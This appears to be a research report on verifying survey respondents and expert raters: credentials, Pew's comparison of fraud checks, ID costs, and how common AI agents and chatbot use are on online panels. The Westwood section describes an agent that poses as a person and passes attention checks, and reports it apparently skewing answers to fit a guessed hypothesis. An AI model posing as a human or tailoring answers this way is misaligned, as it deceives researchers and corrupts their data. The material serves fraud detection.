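One way to hide the other facts uses a hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. For each fact, the regulator picks a secret random number, called a salt, and computes

code = H(salt, fact)

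where H is the hash function. It then signs the list of codes instead of the facts themselves. The nurse's phone sends the signed list, along with the salt and wording for "registered nurse" only. The company recomputes that code and finds it in the list. It can't read the others. Without the salts it could guess her date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matched.

The signed list looks the same every time, so two companies could compare copies and discover that they had dealt with the same nurse. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a validly signed credential without showing the credential.

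Digital credentials would also make it harder to impersonate Dr Marsh. A stranger can copy her licence number but doesn't have the secret key on her phone. The regulator still has to check that it is giving the credential to the right person, but one check serves every verifier. Dr Marsh could lend her phone to a friend, so the company would still have to check who does the work.

### Proof of being human

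*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a credential with a different purpose, which is to show that an account belongs to a real person and not an AI model. A person enrols once with an issuer and can then use the credential with many services without revealing their legal identity. A service can ask for proof that the holder hasn't already used the credential there, or hasn't exceeded a set number of uses.

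This would stop one man from opening four accounts with one credential. But if each of the company's 78 remaining impostors is a real person with one account, it wouldn't remove any of them, and the valid share would stay at 56%.

*Personhood credentials* allows its credential to be combined with others, such as proof of a degree. If nurses prove only that they are registered, without giving their names, the company can't tell whether two applications come from two nurses or from one nurse applying twice. A one-use limit on the personhood credential would let the company reject the repeat application without learning the nurse's name.

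### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The European Union is building a system that could make such checks routine. EU law requires each member state to offer its citizens and residents at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, though most will miss that deadline. The wallet is an app that stores official documents and lets people share only the facts a service needs, and its use is voluntary.

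Nobody had deployed or certified an EUDI wallet by early 2026, according to the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). By September, three of the 27 member states had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 26 October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet vendor iGrant, still listed three wallets in production, eight public pilots and 22 closed pilots across 37 countries inside and outside the EU.

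Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for digital policy, expects the wallet to arrive in the first half of 2027. He said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on 2 December. His statement is hard to reconcile with the three launches, unless he meant wallets with full certification. Countries have also released parts of the system separately. Denmark's app, for example, can already verify age and identity but lacks the wallet's other functions.

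Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026). Estonia is further behind. Its Information System Authority (RIA) opened a tender in May 2026 and could need about a year to sign a contract, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*.

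A working wallet can prove that its owner is a nurse only if a nursing regulator or another trusted body issues a credential to put in it. Daily Baltic's list of planned documents includes identity cards, driving licences and education records, so proof of a degree may come sooner than proof of a professional licence. Organisations that want to request data must also join an official register and obtain a certificate. Because the UK is outside the EU, the chatbot company can't expect most of its nurses to have an EU wallet.

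### What a licence leaves unknown

Even if the company confirmed that all 100 nurses had valid licences and removed every impostor, some of the nurses might grade badly. Suppose they have to spot a wrong insulin dose in a chatbot's answer. Forty of them regularly care for people with diabetes, and 90% of those notice the error, compared with half of the other 60. In total, 66 nurses notice it and 34 miss it.

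A licence shows that somebody once met the minimum standard for a whole profession, but a rating task usually draws on a small part of it. Researchers who survey clinicians often need more than a licence for the same reason. The Australian team required respondents to be registered and working in general practice. The American survey required respondents to have experience with patients who spoke little English, which licensing boards don't record.

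Grading also takes skills that nursing regulators don't test, such as applying a scoring guide the same way to the hundredth answer as to the first. Since every remaining applicant has a licence, the licence can't help the company choose among them. The company would learn more from a short trial in which applicants grade answers whose errors it already knows.

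## Three checks compared on one survey sample

Results from studies of different checks are hard to compare because each team tried its own check on its own participants. In a study published in August 2026, Pew Research Center tried three checks on the same people. It surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in source in November 2024, just after the presidential election. People who failed a check could still finish the survey, so the researchers could work out how using each check to exclude people would have changed the results.

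Any adult in the United States could take part, so nobody had to claim a profession to qualify. The study therefore measures how well the checks catch bogus respondents, but it provides much less evidence about whether they catch people who carefully fake a profession, such as a shop assistant posing as a nurse.

### How the checks worked

A trap question has the same known answer for every honest, attentive person. Pew used four, and the answer to each was "no". In the full sample, 6% of people said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform the researchers made up, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Also, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a class with only two ships.

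The questions about Fizzypress and the railway payments appeared in lists of real platforms and benefits, so they looked like screeners for a paid survey. One "yes" was enough to fail, and 1,963 people (18%) failed. The four percentages add up to 33, so those people gave nearly two false answers each on average. There are far too few retired railway workers to explain the 9% as honest confusion of the defunct agency with the Railroad Retirement Board, which does pay benefits.

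Sentry, a commercial product from CloudResearch, checks people before a survey starts. It asks a few questions designed to expose inattention and a habit of saying yes, plus one open-ended question. It also examines technical data about the device, browser and location. In the Pew sample, 5,369 people (48%) failed at least one part. Among them, 70% had given a poor written answer and 47% had said yes too readily. Only 10% shared a network address with someone else, 7% showed signs of fraud and 1% failed another technical check, so technical checks alone would have missed most of the people Sentry rejected.

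The remaining check used a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters in the United States. At the end of the survey, Pew asked people whether they would share their name and home address, and 49% agreed. The researchers used name, address, age and sex to find voter records for 73% of those who agreed. That left 3,977 people, or 36% of the sample. Political pollsters often use this method, on the theory that someone who gives a real name and address will probably take the other questions seriously.

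### What happened to the data

The researchers couldn't tell which respondents were bogus, so they looked for three signs of bad data before and after each check. They weighted the group that remained after each check to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education and race.

One sign was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew study with 16 such questions, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10, compared with 1% to 2% of people drawn at random.

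The researchers also asked what people would like politicians in Washington to know about their situation. They counted answers such as "Pizza" and "Good service" as problems, but they didn't count blanks, because people could skip questions. Pew used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort most of the answers, after testing it on 1,200 that people had sorted by hand. In that test, GPT-4o's results matched the human sorting 89% of the time.

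The other sign was the effect of answer order. Inattentive people tend to pick options near the top of a list, so the researchers reversed the order for a random half of the sample. In a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it came first, and 34% chose it when it came second. The average difference across 13 questions was 7 percentage points.

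| | No check | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People remaining | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | almost unchanged |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Trap questions and Sentry both improved the data, while matching made it worse on two of the three measures. But some of the measures favor a particular check. Someone who says yes to everything will fail a trap question, so part of the drop from 7% to 1% was inevitable. Sentry has its own written question, which Pew suggests may explain why the written answers were better after Sentry than after the trap questions.

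Answer order is the fairest of the three measures because none of the checks tests for it directly. On it, trap questions did slightly better than Sentry while removing about 3,400 fewer people. Many of the people that only Sentry removed were therefore probably answering honestly, or at least no worse than those who remained. Neither check could have reduced the answer-order effect much further, since even among people aged 65 and over, who seldom looked bogus, the effect was 3 points before any check.

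Matching increased the share of bogus respondents most in the groups where they were already common. Among people who said they were under 30, the share who said yes to at least ten questions rose from 10% to 25%. Among those who said they were Hispanic, it rose from 13% to 18%.

### Why matching made the data worse

Asking for a name and address changed who stayed in the sample. Yes-sayers (people who said yes to at least ten questions) were 12% of those who agreed and 3% of those who refused.

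Consider 1,000 people like those in the Pew sample. The 490 who agree include about 59 yes-sayers, and the 510 who refuse include about 15. Dropping everyone who refuses therefore raises the share of yes-sayers from 7% to 12%. The 358 who match are still about 12% yes-sayers, so matching, which is meant to remove people who gave false details, barely helped.

The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio for each check, the pass rate among the others divided by the pass rate among yes-sayers.

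| Check | Yes-sayers who pass | Others who pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | 11% | 88% | 8 |
| Sentry | 14% | 55% | 4 |
| Voter-file matching | 58% | 34% | 0.6 |

Matching's ratio of 0.6 was worse than the ratio of 1 expected from keeping 36% of the respondents at random. These ratios are approximate because they combine rounded percentages and the researchers weighted each group separately. Given rounding alone, yes-sayers could be about 9% to 15% of the people who gave details but didn't match, so matching may have removed slightly more of them than these figures suggest. The "others" also include bogus respondents who didn't say yes to everything.

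The wording of the request may have contributed. "Are you willing to share your name and home address?" is a yes/no question, so someone who clicks "yes" to everything will agree. That person still has to enter details that match a voter record, but some bogus respondents did. Honest people who valued their privacy had little reason to agree. Among those who refused, answer order changed the result on the immigration question by only 2 points, compared with 9 points in the full sample.

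The researchers could see this because they asked for the name and address last and kept the answers of people who refused. A survey company that asks for identification before the first question can't learn how the people who refused would have answered, so it could make its data worse in the same way without noticing.

A passport and a face check would be harder to fake than a typed address, so they would probably stop more bogus respondents. They would also give honest people more reason to refuse.

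### Who failed

People who said they were Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely than non-Hispanic white respondents to fail the trap questions, and 19 points more likely to fail Sentry. Both checks also flagged people who said they were under 30 especially often. Men were 9 points more likely than women to fail the trap questions and 6 points more likely to fail Sentry. Differences between groups were much smaller for matching, which mostly removed people for harmless reasons, such as privacy or not being registered to vote.

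Pew warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are bad at taking surveys. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to these groups, as in the 2024 analysis of Holocaust denial. One reason may be that surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, so anyone who always says yes is recorded as Hispanic. The menu for year of birth may also have produced false young respondents. It started at 2006, so anyone who picked one of the first few options was recorded as a teenager or a young adult.

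This makes it hard to tell whether a check is fair. If Sentry rejected many genuine Hispanic respondents, that would also raise the Hispanic failure rate. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need people whose ethnicity is known from another source.

### The election estimates

Before any checks, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each. Harris's share was right and Trump's was 2 points too low. Each check turned the tie into a lead for Harris, of 3 points with the trap questions, 6 with Sentry and 7 with matching. Trump won by about 2 points, so every check made the estimated margin less accurate.

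Pew explains this as two errors that cancelled each other out. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Trump. The yes-sayers favoured him by 30 points, and people with problematic written answers favoured him by 29. Many of these respondents probably just name the winner, and they don't seem to have a lasting preference for Republicans. When an earlier study asked about the 2020 election, yes-sayers in three opt-in samples favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points.

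The explanation fits the trap questions well. If 7% of a sample favours Trump by 30 points, removing that group turns a tie into a Harris lead of about 2 points, close to the 3 that the researchers found. The explanation fits matching less well, because matching left a higher share of yes-sayers and should have helped Trump. Perhaps genuine Trump voters were less willing to give their address to a polling organisation, or the people with voter records differed in some other way.

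The estimate of turnout also got worse. Before the checks, 84% of people who said they were registered reported voting, compared with a better estimate of about 77%. Trap questions and Sentry each raised the figure to 87%. The option for having voted came last, so removing people who favoured the top of the list increased the percentage. A researcher who judged the checks only by these results would have abandoned all three, including the two that removed a lot of bad data.

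### Limits of the comparison

The main limit is that nobody knew which respondents were genuine. The three signs of bad data can show that a group improved, but not how many honest people a check removed. One indication is that 57% of the people who failed the trap questions (about 1,100) had said yes to at least ten questions or given a problematic written answer, compared with only 11% of those whom matching removed (about 800). Matching therefore excluded more than three times as many people but caught fewer with obvious problems.

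A second survey of people drawn at random could have provided an outside reference. The polling firm SSRS discusses this approach in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*. Random samples contain few bogus respondents, so an answer that is common in the opt-in sample but almost absent from the random one is suspect.

The whole sample also came through one supplier, CloudResearch, which sells Sentry. Results might differ on other panels, which may contain different kinds of bad respondents. Voter files miss many people who aren't registered, so checking against them removes more genuine respondents from a poll of all adults than from a poll of voters. The trap questions will work less well if researchers reuse them until survey-takers learn that Fizzypress doesn't exist.

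The good results for trap questions are only slightly reassuring for the chatbot company, because there is no reason for the 78 Britons who falsely claim to be nurses, or for an AI model answering on somebody's behalf, to say they have been to space.

### What checks cost honest people

People who refused to give Pew their address had already finished the survey. When people must identify themselves to take part, many don't finish. For *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) advertised a study of romantic media, then sent 1,264 recruits to what looked like another company's website to prove their age. The researchers had built the site, and it never transmitted anyone's documents or photos. Each recruit got one randomly chosen verification method.

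| Method | Completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Looking up an email address | 85% |
| Estimating age from a photo of the face | 51% |
| Photographing a government ID | 21% |
| Photographing a government ID and recording a video selfie | 17% |

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented results for 1,635 people under the same title. About 75% of those asked for a government ID had not completed the check. Promising them that the site would use the ID only to check their age, or would also delete it, made no significant difference. Some people said they didn't trust any private company with their documents, and one disliked linking an ID to what they watched online.

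Nurses applying for paid work would probably be more willing to send ID than strangers who clicked on an advertisement for R-rated film clips. Some recruits may also have left because they had no ID to hand. Still, the experiment shows how large the loss can be. If 21% of both the nurses and the impostors among the chatbot company's 178 British applicants sent a passport, the company would keep 21 nurses and 16 impostors. The valid share would stay at about 56%, because these impostors have genuine British passports. If impostors were twice as willing as nurses to send one, the company would keep 33 impostors and the same 21 nurses, and the valid share would drop to 39%.

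Peter Enns of the survey company Verasight thinks people who rely on surveys for income are the most willing to send identification. *How Standard Approaches to ID Verification Bias Survey Data* (Enns, 2026) cites a competitor that requires an ID, where a reported 84% of respondents use desktop computers. This evidence is weak because the competitor's tasks may be easier on a desktop, and Verasight sells a panel that doesn't check everyone's ID. But Enns's prediction agrees with what happened when Pew asked for addresses.

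Other honest people can't comply because they lack the required documents. University of Maryland's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity if SAVE America Act Passed* estimates that 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID. Many more lack a particular document. In California, according to VoteRiders, 35% of citizens aged 18 to 24 have no current driving licence, compared with 8% of older adults. The figure is 34% for people earning under $30,000 a year and 2% for those earning over $100,000. A project that accepts only driving licences will therefore exclude more young and poor people, though accepting passports as well would let some of them take part. Worldwide, about 800 million people lack official proof of identity, many of them children, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal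 identity*.

People who do send documents risk having them stolen. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed a data breach, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld about a lawsuit over the breach, cites reports that the stolen data included Social Security numbers and about 3 terabytes of video and identity records, some of them government documents. Those details are allegations, and Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims. If they are true, the experts who sent documents are now easier to impersonate, because someone with a scan of a doctor's passport could use it to pass another project's document check.

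### Wrongly suspecting people

Checks that don't ask for documents can also harm honest participants. *Preventing and detecting fraud in web-based surveys with in-person recruitment* (Ballard, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of families living in hotels in DeKalb County, Georgia. The researchers knocked on doors at 42 hotels, offered each household a $25 gift card for completing the anonymous online survey, and scored every response on ten signs of fraud.

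Of the 246 completed surveys, 59.7% shared a network address with another survey. Shared addresses are expected when families use the same hotel Wi-Fi or borrow the researchers' tablets, and the team eventually classified 85.9% of the surveys with shared addresses as valid. Rejecting all of them would have discarded about 126 valid surveys, more than half of the final sample.

The team judged 25 surveys suspicious based on their total scores and wrote to the people who had submitted them. Fourteen replied, and nine of those could confirm their details. The team excluded the other 16 surveys, including 11 from people who never answered. Some of the 11 may have been real parents who had moved out or missed the email.

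*Striking a Balance* (Cho, Lewis and Broden Arciprete, 2025) describes the same risk in interviews, especially when people from marginalised groups discuss sensitive subjects. Some of the articles it reviews recommend turning suspects away politely, for example by saying that too many people volunteered. This avoids an argument, but a genuine participant who is told this has no reason to offer proof. If Ballard and colleagues had done the same, they would have lost nine valid surveys.

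Whether to pay suspected impostors is harder to settle. An impostor who gets paid may come back, but someone wrongly accused loses money they earned and may badly need. Cho and colleagues suggest asking the ethics board in advance how to handle such cases, and mention paying people for the part they completed. When the payment is a $25 gift card, paying anyone whose case remains doubtful seems better than risking withholding earned money from a family living in a hotel.

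Participants also have a right to know what they are agreeing to. NORC's review notes that withholding a study's subject until people have passed the screener may conflict with informed consent. Researchers can usually reduce this conflict by telling people that some questions test eligibility, but not which answers qualify. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* recommends describing the checks in the study's information sheet and designing them with people from the groups concerned.

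### Why researchers verify anyway

Honest people can also suffer when nobody checks who participants are. Sharma, McPhail and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research*, advertised on Facebook for families of Australian children with neurodevelopmental disorders and offered an A$50 voucher. Within 24 hours, 254 people expressed interest. The team selected 25 and held one focus group and two interviews. To respect people's privacy, it let them keep their cameras off and type instead of speaking.

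All three members of the focus group then asked for a different voucher, and the team realised that the one it had sent worked only in Australia. The team's two interviewees had the same voice. Nearly 80% of those who completed the survey said they were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, compared with 3.8% of Australia's population. The researchers concluded that every volunteer was probably an impostor. They relied partly on network locations, which can be wrong, but the matching voices and the voucher requests are hard to explain if the volunteers were genuine.

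If a genuine mother had joined that focus group, she might have described her child's illness to people who were only pretending to have children with similar illnesses. Sharma and colleagues count this as an ethical harm, separate from any damage to the data. Impostors can also change what a study recommends, so patients could get a service designed around invented problems. *Impostor Syndrome* (Rand, McGraw and colleagues, 2025) compared impostors' answers with those of valid participants and found that including the impostors meaningfully changed the findings, with implications for policy.

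Some studies have enough at stake to justify asking everyone for identification. An impostor in a trial may not have the condition being treated, so a drug that works could look ineffective. *Lessons Learned Identifying and Controlling Fraudulent Participation in Online Randomized Trials* reports that phone and video screening, a manual checklist and a government photo ID together let researchers stop fraud as it happened.

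Enns recommends asking for an ID only when something looks wrong, such as several accounts on one tablet. Housemates can prove they are different people, and most participants never have to send a document. This suits a panel where most people are honest, but it would work less well for the chatbot company, because a careful impostor with one account and one laptop would never trigger the check. The company could instead look up every applicant's registration and send a code to a work address. That would still exclude some nurses, but the company wouldn't have to store anyone's passport.

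## When an AI model answers for the respondent

Looking up a registration and sending a code to a hospital address can establish that an applicant is a nurse, but not who will do the grading. A nurse could pass both checks and then paste every question into a chatbot, giving the company the model's judgement instead of the nurse's judgement it paid for.

An AI agent, a program that can read web pages and act on them, could also complete an entire survey while posing as a human, with no person taking part.

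### An agent that takes the whole survey

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Westwood (2025) built an agent of this kind. For each run, the program drew a new age, gender, race, education, income, state and political party, with probabilities based on census estimates. OpenAI's model o4-mini then answered in character and kept a record of its answers to keep later ones consistent. Agents assigned higher incomes reported higher rents. One playing an 88-year-old woman said she had three children but spent no time at children's sports because hers had grown up.

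Westwood tested the agent on 20 attention checks from published research. Nine tested reading comprehension, eight asked the respondent to follow an instruction, two asked for a promise to pay attention and one tested reasoning. The agent answered each question 300 times and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". That figure is the share of 6,000 answers to single attention-check questions that passed, not the share of fake respondents that got past a real panel's defences. If each of the 300 profiles answered all 20 questions, the ten errors affected at most ten profiles, so at least 290 passed every check. To save time, Westwood collected these answers directly from the model, without the part of the program that operates a web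 page. The 99.8% therefore doesn't cover checks on devices, locations or mouse movements, although Westwood separately showed the full system entering answers on the survey site Qualtrics.

The agent did well on other kinds of question too. It never claimed an impossible experience such as visiting the moon, so trap questions like those that worked well in Pew's survey would probably not catch it. Tasks that few people can do, such as translating into Mandarin, exposed it only about 2% of the time. It was less convincing on US state capitals, naming 75% correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

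A few such respondents could change the result of a close poll. If a candidate leads by one point among 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people, and 17 fake answers would reverse it. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. Moving the new result outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents. People who lie could do the same damage, but an agent costs about five cents per survey, and a typical survey pays $1.50.

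Agents can also distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood used an AI agent to repeat a study that asks whether the United States should attack a country, described to some respondents as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy. In an earlier replication with human participants, 50% supported attacking the non-democracy and 41% the democracy, a gap of 9 points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. When asked, the agent usually guessed the researchers' hypothesis, and Westwood thinks it answered to suit that guess. It may also have learned about the original study in training. In both cases, adding agents to the sample would make the effect look larger than it is.

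### Passing a survey and keeping an account

Westwood's critics accept that an agent can complete a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that taking part repeatedly in a managed panel without being noticed is much harder. The agent would need to get an account accepted by the panel, build a believable history and avoid resembling its operator's other accounts. Leib Litman of CloudResearch, in the Association for Psychological Science article, compares the two tasks to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault.

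As a rough example, suppose a panel has 100,000 genuine members and a pollster needs 1,600 of them. If fake members are as likely as genuine ones to be invited and to reply, an attacker needs about 1,060 fake accounts to get 17 into the poll. If only one genuine member in ten replies to an invitation but the AI agents running the fake accounts always do, about 106 accounts are enough. An attacker would find it hard to create even that many on a panel that checks a passport and a face for each account.

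Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, says that survey fraud pays only at scale, which platforms prevent by allowing one account per person and limiting the supply of studies. These limits should deter a professional fraudster, but they may not deter an ordinary member, who can lend a real account to an agent as easily as to another person and earn $1.50 for five cents' worth of computing. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be sampled, but points out that checking identity at the start doesn't guarantee that a human finishes the survey.

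Many of the critics have a commercial interest. Gordon, who works for Prolific, co-wrote the reply with Rothschild, who used to advise the company. Prolific sells access to participants and offers a tool for detecting bots. Its chief executive, Bradley, advertises a guarantee that pays researchers twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent. CloudResearch and Verasight, which published similar arguments, also sell access to verified panels. The journal PNAS rejected the reply. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), the journal also gave Westwood's paper a prize.

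Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly fair, since according to the paper, the code for generating answers is public and only the scripts for submitting them are withheld. Gordon is right that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people, a limitation Westwood acknowledges. This doesn't undermine the main result, because an agent can pass an attention check without answering like a typical human.

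### How many agents are on real panels

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI agents among actual survey respondents. The study recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and ran an automated check on each one's browser environment. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were poor, but AI chatbots given the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. This suggests that most of the flagged respondents were simple scripted bots rather than AI agents.

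Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study and created the detection tool. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and objects that outside researchers can't test the tool. In Prolific's own trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans completed, but the 125 surveys came from only five agents. If the tool can't recognise some other agent, the study will have counted that agent as a person.

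*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with a different set of tests. The failure rate ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and about 40% for MTurk.

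Some of those who failed were certainly human. If 2.4% of genuine online participants fail and agents always fail, about 4% of the Prolific sample were agents. But genuine participants may fail more often at home than in a laboratory, because they may be more distracted or ask a chatbot for help. If 5% of them fail at home, the estimate for agents drops to about 1%, so the results of this study and Prolific's may not differ much.

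*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026), an economics working paper by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, compared online participants with AI agents and people in a laboratory. One of the team's checks, described on the Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, shows four numbers one at a time in a short video and asks the respondent to type them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that cites the team's results, reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. If any agents among the Prolific respondents passed no more often than the tested ones, they made up at most about 2.4% of the sample.

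Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that agents were rare on Prolific in early 2026 and that MTurk had a serious problem of some kind. They can't rule out a small number of agents good enough to pass every test. The results may also soon be out of date. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Researchers can also mistake people for AI agents, as they did when they took respondents abroad for bots. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on patterns in response times. A critic replied, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted that its evidence was insufficient but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

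### People who ask a chatbot for the answer

Early estimates of how many online workers used AI varied widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a model to summarise a text. In a survey of around 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used AI in some of their survey work. In their own surveys in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin found apparent AI use among fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. They relied on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm who had used a model.

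These figures measured different things. If a survey asks whether people have ever used ChatGPT in a study, someone who did so once in 500 studies counts as a user. People would also naturally use a chatbot to summarise a text, so the rate for that task may be much higher than the rate for opinion surveys.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided much of this uncertainty by persuading 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to donate their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for conversations that took place during a study and had a model classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

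| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who had ever used ChatGPT for an answer | 68% |
| Submissions with such help | 7,100 (1.0%) |
| Share of assisted submissions from the 21 heaviest users | 64% |
| Assisted submissions that researchers approved for payment | 99.6% |
| Unassisted submissions that researchers approved for payment | 99.7% |

Even the heaviest users did most studies without ChatGPT. The paper reports that leaving out those 21 workers lowers the overall rate by 59%, which implies that the 21 used ChatGPT in about 5.5% of their own submissions. The researchers found no clear increase in use over the three years. Among assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 had chats showing that the study prohibited AI, and the workers were paid for all 60.

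The true rate could be higher. About three quarters of these workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. Only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original chat-history study completed it and donated their histories, and anyone who cheated heavily had a reason not to. But the rate among all Prolific workers could be lower, because the researchers studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

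The 1% figure also may not apply to people who produce training data for AI developers. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in studies that took longer and paid more, and expert rating work is often long and well paid.

### The dismissed OpenAI contractors

Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying workers to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. The contractors rated and criticised ChatGPT's responses, on projects that could include more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people were let go for using AI "all the time", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes experts from a project when it confirms they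 have used AI to complete a task.

The suppliers caught people using AI by having other contractors review their work. Reviewers looked for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. An internal document told them to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. It banned AI-detection software as unreliable and told reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because workers who knew the signs could hide them more easily. Reviewers also posted examples in Slack channels and asked each other whether AI had written them, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes.

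One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This is good evidence that reviewers were sometimes right, but not of how often they were wrong. Agreement among reviewers on Slack isn't evidence of that either, since they may share the same mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like.

Withholding reasons also makes mistakes harder to correct. A doctor who always writes in tidy paragraphs, or who finishes quickly because the case is easy, can't explain this if nobody tells her what looked suspicious. The company could protect its methods and still be fairer by asking her to talk through a recent piece of work before it decides, since she should be able to explain a judgement she made herself.

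### How often a suspicion is right

As with failed screening questions, a suspicion is more likely to be wrong when few people are cheating. Suppose reviewers suspect 80% of AI-written work and 2% of human-written work. If 200 of 1,000 pieces are AI-written, the reviewers will suspect 160 of those and 16 human-written ones, so 9% of their suspicions will be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written, they will suspect 8 of those and about 20 human-written ones, so 71% will be wrong.

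These error rates are invented, and real reviewers may do worse. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text. They also note that detection software is unreliable even on long passages, and survey answers are usually short. People have also begun to use words that chatbots favour, so honest writers may look increasingly suspicious.

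Records of how someone typed are better evidence than style, but they can also mislead. The Survey Data Quality Lab's check treats an answer as typed by hand if the respondent pressed keys, pasted nothing and never added more than 50 characters without typing them. Honest raters will fail this check if they draft answers in Word and paste them in, or if they write their own judgement in Portuguese and use a translation program to put it into English. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had polished an answer or invented it, and counted both as AI use.

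Data quality fell when Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, so blocking it may not help. Checks on writing also miss a lot of AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, about half of the assisted submissions included help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other short, fixed answers, which leave no prose to check.

Because a few workers accounted for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. A single quick answer or pasted paragraph is weak evidence of AI use. The same signs in 40 of a worker's 50 projects would justify asking the worker about them, though a consistent habit such as drafting in Word would produce the same pattern.

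### What happens to expertise checks

Chatbots also help people without expertise pass as experts. Without chatbots, the earlier question about a routine ward task raised the valid share from 34% to 71%. The table shows how that share changes if some impostors ask a chatbot that answers correctly 95% of the time, as often as the nurses do.

| Impostors who ask a chatbot | Impostors who pass | Likelihood ratio | Valid share after the question |
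|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.75 | 71% |
| Half | 57.5% | 1.65 | 45% |
| All | 95% | 1 | 34% |

In the bottom row, the question is useless. A harder one could be worse, because more real nurses than chatbots may get an obscure question wrong.

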